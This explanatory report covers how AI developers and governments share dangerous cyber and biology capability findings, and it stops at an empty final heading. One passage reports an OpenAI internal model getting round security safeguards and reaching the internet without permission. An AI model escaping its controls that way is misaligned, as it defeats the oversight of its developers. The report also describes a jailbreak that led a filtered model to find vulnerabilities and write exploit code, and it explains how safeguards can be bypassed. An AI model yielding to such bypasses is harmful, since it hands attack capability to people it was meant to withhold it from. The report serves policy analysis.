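# Who Should See Dangerous Capability Findings Before the Public Does

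## What counts as a dangerous capability finding, and what can be shared?

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, test each new model for abilities that could help someone do severe harm. Much of the attention goes to breaking into computer systems and making biological or chemical weapons. A dangerous capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do such harm or materially help a person do it. The developer usually has the result before the model goes on sale. Someone then has to decide who else learns of it, in how much detail, and how long before the public does.

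In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave the test results at length, but the company did not release the model to the public. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Such partners are early recipients, meaning people or organisations that get a finding, or the model itself, before the public does. Their head start is the time between when they learn of a capability and when attackers or the public have it. An embargo is their agreement to keep the information private until a set date or event.

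The threshold for "materially help" is a matter of judgement. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal for an early-warning system, drew on interviews with 66 experts, many of whom complained that existing definitions were too vague. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading of its own policy, many models already give "significant help" to weapons makers simply by making them more productive. It sets a higher threshold for novel weapons, roughly the help someone would get from constant access to a world-leading expert.

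### How a test produces a finding

A capability evaluation gives a model a task that stands in for part of an attack and scores the result. The older cyber tests are puzzles from hacking competitions. Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, so they no longer distinguish a strong model from a very strong one. In a harder test, the model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software. Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for the previous model. However, the model may have seen these flaws in its training data, which makes them less reliable as test material.

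In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the model on zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, because no model can have memorised them. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported no bug or wrote a bug report with a working demonstration. Many copies ran in parallel on different files, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found, among other flaws, a 27-year-old one that lets a remote attacker crash the machine.

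Outside testers also used cyber ranges, which are mock networks with typical weaknesses. Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours, but failed on a range that imitated industrial control systems. The ranges lacked active defenders, so the success is evidence only about weakly protected networks.

Nobody builds a biological weapon to test a model. Developers instead use knowledge questions, experts who probe the model and grade its help, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the previous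 model, and nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8 errors. The groups were small, and even a perfect protocol leaves difficult laboratory work to do.

A successful search for zero-day vulnerabilities gives the developer a working exploit, which becomes less dangerous as people install the fix, while a biology trial produces a judgment of how much the model helps, along with transcripts and protocols that no software update will make harmless.

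The public normally learns of this from the system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three of the more detailed cards from spring 2025 against a reporting standard. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one card, and seven were not even partly met by any. No card gave a sample question, the full procedure for drawing out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's mind.

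The gaps can mislead readers. In OpenAI's system card, o3 scored 59% on a virology test, level with the older o1. When the test's makers later used a harder answer format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that a reader of the card would have missed.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, so even a full account of their findings may understate that harm.

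### Results from before the safeguards

A model on sale normally has safeguards, which include training to refuse dangerous requests and filters on its inputs and outputs. Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report results from both versions, because either set alone can mislead. Tests of the safeguarded model show whether the safeguards work, while tests of the helpful-only version estimate the harm an attacker could do without them. That estimate matters because attackers can get round the safeguards by tricking the model with a jailbreak prompt, retraining it through a fine-tuning service, or stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights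 and run it, so attackers don't need to steal them.

Their own experiment shows how much the two kinds of result can differ. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% on some 400 multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. The researchers then reworded the questions as openly dangerous requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and o1 with 10–15%. o1 was therefore a much safer product, even though its underlying knowledge was about the same. The sample of 39 questions is small, and the researchers had to estimate the underlying knowledge from public versions of the models because companies keep the versions without safeguards private.

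Of the six companies whose practice Bowen and colleagues reviewed, only OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly published results from before safeguards were added, and only OpenAI had presented them alongside results from after. Some of the reasons for this are legitimate. A helpful-only version is itself a security risk, and a company may think it only needs to show either that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards hold. Government and outside testers also mostly worked with the safeguarded product, so they could not supply the missing results.

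At least one company has since changed its practice. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5, whose filters route cyber requests to an older model, performed about as well as that model on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Fable 5 on skills such as exploit development. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work.

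### Five levels of detail

"Sharing a finding" can mean any of five things, which run roughly from least to most sensitive:

1. That the capability exists.
2. The scores.
3. The test method and the transcripts, which record what the model did.
4. The harmful outputs themselves, such as zero-days or virus protocols.
5. Access to the model.

Access to the model comes last because anyone who has it can produce more of everything listed above. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (asking questions and reading answers), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals) and white-box access (a full view of the internals and the ability to retrain the model). Even black-box access to a helpful-only model can be dangerous, since a malicious tester could use it to mount a cyberattack.

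A transcript of a successful break-in shows how it was done, so somebody must redact it before it is safe to pass on. Even the news that a capability exists can do harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) bases its case for early warning on at least one of two conditions: attackers do not yet know that the capability is available, or they know but cannot get access to a system that has it. Where a comparable open-weight model is already out, the second condition fails, and keeping quiet about the capability protects very little.

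A developer can sometimes prove that it has a finding without revealing it. Carlini and colleagues withheld details of more than 99% of the flaws they had found because nobody had fixed them yet. For several of these flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that reveals nothing useful about its contents but lets anyone check later that it has not changed. They promised to publish the documents once the disclosure process for each flaw was complete, at most 135 days after reporting it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a similar step for research in general, in which researchers announce that material exists and why it is restricted, then release it when the risk has fallen.

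For biology, the fullest scheme is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The Forum is an industry body, and the brief records the early thinking of its member companies. It sorts information into three tiers:

| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Public | Research question, field of biology, outline of methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, public benchmark results, limitations |
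| Trusted networks (government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers, key vendors) | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, outline of techniques used to strengthen the model |
| Private (the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies) | Specific ways to make a model give hazardous output, training data, private datasets |

Information about a model's weak points can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed them, or after a preset time such as twelve months. Many experts wanted the public tier to include techniques for strengthening a model, but the Forum found too little agreement to put them there.

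What can be shared depends largely on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the brief allows researchers to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond an overall risk level. If the claim is that a model lacks an ability, some experts want more openness than usual so that outsiders can check it. The public would then get the fullest account when the news is good. That is defensible as a precaution, but only people inside the trusted network could check bad news. The brief also has tiers only for information, not for access to the model.

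### Who might receive a finding

A developer's home government can act in ways no company can, such as ordering tests of similar models, hardening public systems, or warning allied governments. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Safety institutes do the technical checking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models, often before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests them under agreements with developers.

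Possible recipients outside government include rival developers, whose own models may have the same ability, and the makers of affected products, from operating systems to synthetic DNA. They also include critical infrastructure operators, which run services such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications, and independent researchers, who may catch what the developer missed. Trusted partners are organisations chosen for early access to a model. In US policy, the developer and the federal government choose them together. The public, which includes attackers, is told last.

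### One finding, from test to publication

Developers can start sharing information about a model's risks before they discover a dangerous capability, such as skill at finding flaws in a widely used operating system. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training and to be open about it, except where openness would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They would still give more detail to trusted actors, such as their home governments.

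*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things a company could share at this stage: the training dates, the computing power, the training data, the expected capability level, the plan for monitoring surprises, the location and ownership of the computing cluster, the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. A forecast of strong cyber skills would let a safety institute reserve staff. The government could also compare the forecast with the planned computing power and data, and ask questions if they did not match. Belfield would tell the public whether security is sufficient and give the details to the home government. For most other items, Belfield describes both the commercial sensitivity and the public benefit but does not say which should prevail. A forecast cannot replace a test, because training can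 produce unexpected results.

Halfway through training the test comes back. The model has found sixty flaws, five of which let a stranger take over a machine from across the internet. What each recipient could now do depends on what it gets:

| Recipient | Existence and scores | Method and transcripts | The flaws | The model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Order tests of other models | Repeat the test | Shield its own machines, or keep the flaws for spying | Search its own systems, or an adversary's |
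| Allied governments | Alert their own agencies | Test models made at home | As the home government | As the home government |
| Safety institute | Plan its own test | Check the scores | Confirm how serious they are | Test it with and without safeguards |
| Rival developer | Check its own model; learn how far behind it is | Copy the test and the techniques | Protect its own machines | Study and imitate it |
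| Maker of the system | Put engineers on call | Look for similar flaws | Fix them | Find and fix the rest |
| Infrastructure operator | Prepare for urgent updates | Little, without specialists | Isolate exposed machines before a fix exists | Search its own networks |
| Independent researcher | Question the claim | Replicate it, find errors | Help with the fix | Find what the developer missed |
| Public, with attackers | Judge the developer; attackers learn what is possible | Attackers try the method on other models | Attackers hit every machine without the fix | Anyone can find new flaws |

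At first only the developer knows. It can tighten security around the weights, pause the training, and have people confirm that the flaws are real. It then tells the maker of the operating system through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before publishing it, usually with a deadline. The maker could repair all sixty flaws without knowing that an AI found them, but it would then have no reason to expect the next several hundred. The AI's role is the least sensitive fact about the finding, but it matters for planning.

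The government, by contrast, can prepare without the details of any single flaw, but it needs to know how the developer tested the model and what safeguards exist. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that the developer report to one coordinating office, which would pass serious cases to the responsible agencies, such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for cyber cases. The report would identify the model and give all relevant test results, the planned safeguards and the computing power used. The coordinator would not need to pass on some details, such as the names of the people involved. Of the recipients, the safety institute has the best claim to the helpful-only model, because a test of the safeguarded product could miss the dangerous capability.

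Infrastructure operators and allied governments can start preparing with only the warning, by listing the machines that run the affected system and arranging staff for emergency updates. Rival developers need little more than the warning to test their own models, although they would also learn from the scores where they stand in the market.

When the maker's first fixes are ready, the developer publishes a system card. It discloses that the capability exists, gives the scores and outlines the method, with hashes for the flaws that are not yet fixed. The developer publishes the technical details of each flaw when its fix goes out. Attackers can study those details too, so from that day any hospital or water company that has not installed the update is more exposed than before.

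## How do AI companies choose who gets early access?

AI companies have mostly chosen early recipients themselves, through their own access programmes. Anthropic began in April 2026 with a hand-picked list, Project Glasswing, and by October it was taking applications through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak. Both companies give approved defenders models that can find and exploit software flaws, and give everyone else versions that block much of that work.

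### Project Glasswing

The public first learned of Claude Mythos in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published a draft blog post that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Shares in seven security companies fell 5% to 11% after Fortune reported on the model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*.

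On 7 April Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners. Four are large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and Google, which trains competing models) and three make chips or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco). The others are the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. Many partners had received the model several weeks before the announcement. On launch day the public learned that the capability existed, how the model had scored and roughly how Anthropic had tested it, while about 50 organisations had the model itself.

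Partners were to use Mythos Preview for defensive security work, such as searching their own code and open-source code for flaws, or staging attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and let open-source maintainers apply for access.

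Partners had a looser duty to share lessons. They would pass information and good practice to each other "to the extent they're able", so a company that kept its methods to itself would break no published rule. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any fixes it could disclose.

Anthropic's main argument for holding the model back was that both defenders and the company itself needed time. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to fix the most widely used software before then. It also still had to develop filters to catch the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less risky model first.

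On 2 June Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covered industries the first group had largely missed, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many maintain code that other organisations depend on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model, but the announcement did not specify them.

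When Anthropic expanded access, it published something close to a selection rule. In April it had said only that the partners' systems made up a very large share of what attackers can target worldwide. It now said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This reasoning favours a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals over any single hospital. That makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible per partner, since one repair to shared code can reach everyone who uses it. But Anthropic made the estimates itself, and the figure applied only to "most" partners. Anthropic also released the figure at the same time as its decision, so no organisation could have used it beforehand to argue for a place.

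### Giving out less than the whole model

A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which offered most of the model's abilities but had filters to block the most dangerous ones. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they caught some harmless requests, but on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government.

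The public could now use a Mythos-class model for most tasks other than those attackers want it for. But the arrangement is only as effective as its filters, because anyone who gets past them has roughly the same access as the vetted partners.

In August Anthropic began to offer some of Mythos 5's results without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt and steer a model directly. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less room to do harm. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with a severity rating and a suggested fix for each. Customers cannot ask it to write an exploit, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic also started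 working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

This arrangement could reach a hospital or water company that has no specialists and would never apply for direct access. Some risk remains because attackers can also use a list of unfixed flaws, so the arrangement's safety depends on customers scanning only their own code.

### The Cyber Verification Program

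On 6 October Anthropic extended an existing application scheme, which had covered its less restricted models, to the Mythos line. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised break-in tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
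| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. Organisations must attest to security controls, which are stricter at higher tiers and, for Red Team Access, include background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A firm that tests other companies' security can prove itself with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or test report.

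Anthropic normally keeps users' data to watch for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. At every tier, it bans extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it alone decides whether to narrow or withdraw access.

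All three tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid subscription can apply to use one for defensive work. Six months earlier, Anthropic had limited its predecessor to about 50 organisations. The safeguards still vary by tier, so this researcher would not get everything a professional attack team gets.

Specialized Access is much harder to get. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application, and the applicant must show what work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Yet Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into this tier, so the organisations it picked in the spring now have access that most later applicants will not get.

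### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has matched access to the risk of the work. In May 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak had three levels of access, according to CyberScoop. General users got the standard GPT-5.5, and security professionals doing defensive work got a version with "Trusted Access for Cyber". The most capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was in preview for specialised uses under controlled conditions.

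OpenAI changed its access levels in August. Daybreak Blue gives members the company's leading general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, according to The Stack. Daybreak Red lets members carry out authorised attacks using a model trained for security.

Organisations apply to OpenAI through a form. According to OpenAI's instructions for applicants, an outside company, Persona, verifies that the business is what it claims to be, and OpenAI then runs its own checks before deciding whether to grant access to Blue, Red or both. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. OpenAI's published factors are identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem.

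OpenAI monitors approved users, limits what they may do and requires legal attestations. It acknowledges that reducing a model's safeguards adds risk, because people may misuse the model or the model may act against instructions. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI's reason for widening access anyway, which is that "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders is crucial" to speeding up cyber defence.

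Organisations outside the programme can benefit from the models through a partner that has access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security companies such as Cloudflare and Sophos. They can use the models on behalf of their customers, but the customers do not get the models. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are on this list and were also Glasswing launch partners, so these three large security firms had early access from both developers. OpenAI says the safeguards for this work "can include" identity checks, logging and human oversight, depending on the job, which does not commit it to using any one of them in every case.

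Open-source projects have a separate route. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits founded Patch the Planet to help widely used projects fix the flaws that AI finds. ITPro reported in June that more than 30 projects had joined, including Python and cURL. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used over six months. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the offer gives priority to those short of resources. Anthropic's original $100 million in credits went to organisations it had already chosen, many of them among the world's richest companies.

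OpenAI's most tightly held security model is GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. The company published a system card with it, so the public could read about the model's capabilities but not use it. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) explains that only a small number of approved customers got the model at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks if misused. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory entry and therefore a weaker source, adds that customers need Daybreak Red plus a further approval, and that OpenAI plans to include all Red members later. It also relays a report that OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability "Critical" under its own safety framework,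 up from "High" for the previous security model.

### Which criteria are public?

Anthropic's October rules are the most specific that either Anthropic or OpenAI has published. A testing firm can read the list of accepted evidence and judge its own chances, although meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic judges that application too. OpenAI's four factors are harder to use because the company hasn't weighted them, and reasonable reviewers could easily disagree about which applicant would do more for the "ecosystem". That case is harder for a hospital's two-person IT team to make than for a large security vendor, even if the hospital needs the help more.

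AI companies have explained their earliest choices the least. Anthropic described what its April partners had in common, but did not say why it chose these eleven over their competitors or who the other 40 or so were. Attackers could use a public list of everyone with access to Mythos Preview to decide whom to steal from. That is a reason to keep some names private, but a weaker reason to keep the criteria private.

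Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Since the summer, the companies may have shared that power with the US government. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was dictating which organisations could use the models, though the White House called participation voluntary. If the report is right, the published criteria explain only part of any decision.

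### Anthropic's pause on general release

As of early December 2026, the public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without Fable's strong cyber and biology safeguards, and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic has a cyber programme, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also points biomedical organisations to a Life Sciences Verification Program. The company has newer models that it has put off launching.

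In a 30 November essay that mainly proposes new laws, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous use (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had found the classifiers below the standard that more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

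Some news reports confused this pause on general release with another decision in the same essay, to delay the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted the extra time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the training delay does not affect models already on sale. The release pause applies to models that Anthropic could otherwise have launched. It ends when the filters are good enough, and Amodei gave no date for that.

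The pause may give approved users a longer head start. When Anthropic opened its three tiers in October, it promised members access to its most capable models, including "new models moving forward". The announced pause does not rule out giving a new model to vetted organisations while the public waits. If Anthropic does so, their head start will last until the filters are good enough, which could take weeks or many months. Outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, which Anthropic has given "employee-like access", may see new models even earlier.

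Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the pause is necessary. In April Anthropic published detailed test results and several examples of real flaws alongside its decision to withhold Mythos Preview. The November passage names no model and gives no test results. Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a response to any incident, but a company can have a worrying test result without an incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption had spread over the previous weekend. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as overblown or mistaken.

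Amodei (2026) argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company's restraint can push others to follow. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which customers, job applicants and the press reward responsible practices until competitors adopt them. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes that delay to an internal model having got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

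Anthropic's pause applies only to Anthropic. In June, the company expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Six months have now passed.

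## What do governments see before release?

A government usually sees an unreleased model only because the developer lets it. The United States and Britain test models before release under voluntary agreements. The European Union and several US states have made some reporting compulsory, but most of it is due on the day of release or after something has gone wrong. Whether a government learns of a dangerous capability before release therefore depends largely on the developer's goodwill, or its fear of what the government might do otherwise.

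A 2023 US executive order required developers to share safety test results with the government before releasing new models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Claude Mythos Preview revived the idea. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the government came to see the model as a national security risk, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120.

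### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced about 150 new Glasswing members. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities, and the agencies use it to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is consulted on the design of the process but is not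 listed among those the director consults on individual designations.

Keeping such a benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to score just under the threshold, and for foreign governments to learn which abilities most worry the US government. But it also means that a developer cannot work out whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA has treated two companies alike. The order does let agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

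The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that gave expert help with a virus protocol but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, even if its developer found the results very worrying.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply to that access. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

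The order counts the 30 days back from the day the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give the partners the model on 1 September, the government can have it from 2 August. The order therefore caps the government's head start over the partners, but it doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public, which might get it a week later, a year later, or never.

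The developer and the government choose those partners together. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no maximum number of partners, no rule about nationality, and no process for applying or appealing. Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no enforceable rights, so an organisation that is left out cannot use it to sue for a place. The closest the order comes to guidance on whom to choose is a separate section that directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

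The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. But officials keep their powers under other laws, such as export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The clearinghouse

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws so that organisations do not duplicate each other's work. It is also meant to confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

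The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). It was already operating by then, and its participants included open-source software providers, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws and patches, meant to help maintainers handle duplicate reports and decide which bugs to fix first. If five companies point similar models at the same operating system, its maintainers may receive the same bug five times, along with hundreds of others. However, a developer could report every bug its model found without telling the government how capable the model was, what it scored, or how easily someone could bypass its safeguards.

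### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

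The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

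Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass was real but gave attackers no abilities they didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not given its own interpretation of the evidence.

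In this case the government had the report before Anthropic did, the reverse of the usual order. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. In the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of cyber capabilities. But after release someone else found a narrow bypass, which was enough to take the model off the market.

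Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard, which would cover their own models.

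On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in the words of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. At first Anthropic could restore it only for a set of US organisations, and it kept negotiating over the rest, including its foreign partners. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The more dangerous version of the model came back first because the government could approve a short list of users more easily than filters meant to work against any user.

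OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber and science offices had asked the company to limit the release to a small set of government-approved partners. It called this the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that only around 20 companies got the preview. The limit covered all three versions of the model, including the cheapest.

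It is unclear how much say the government had over the list of partners. Axios and Bloomberg both report that the government approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose them and officials did not object. OpenAI also said the arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them.

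In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was below the company's highest danger level for cyber. It found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI published these results and a system card when the preview began, so the public learned what the model could do on the day the 20 companies got it, but had to wait to use it.

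The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops more harmless coding requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) observed that the government's role in future releases was still unsettled. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the voluntary scheme is voluntary in name only.

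### The unpublished framework

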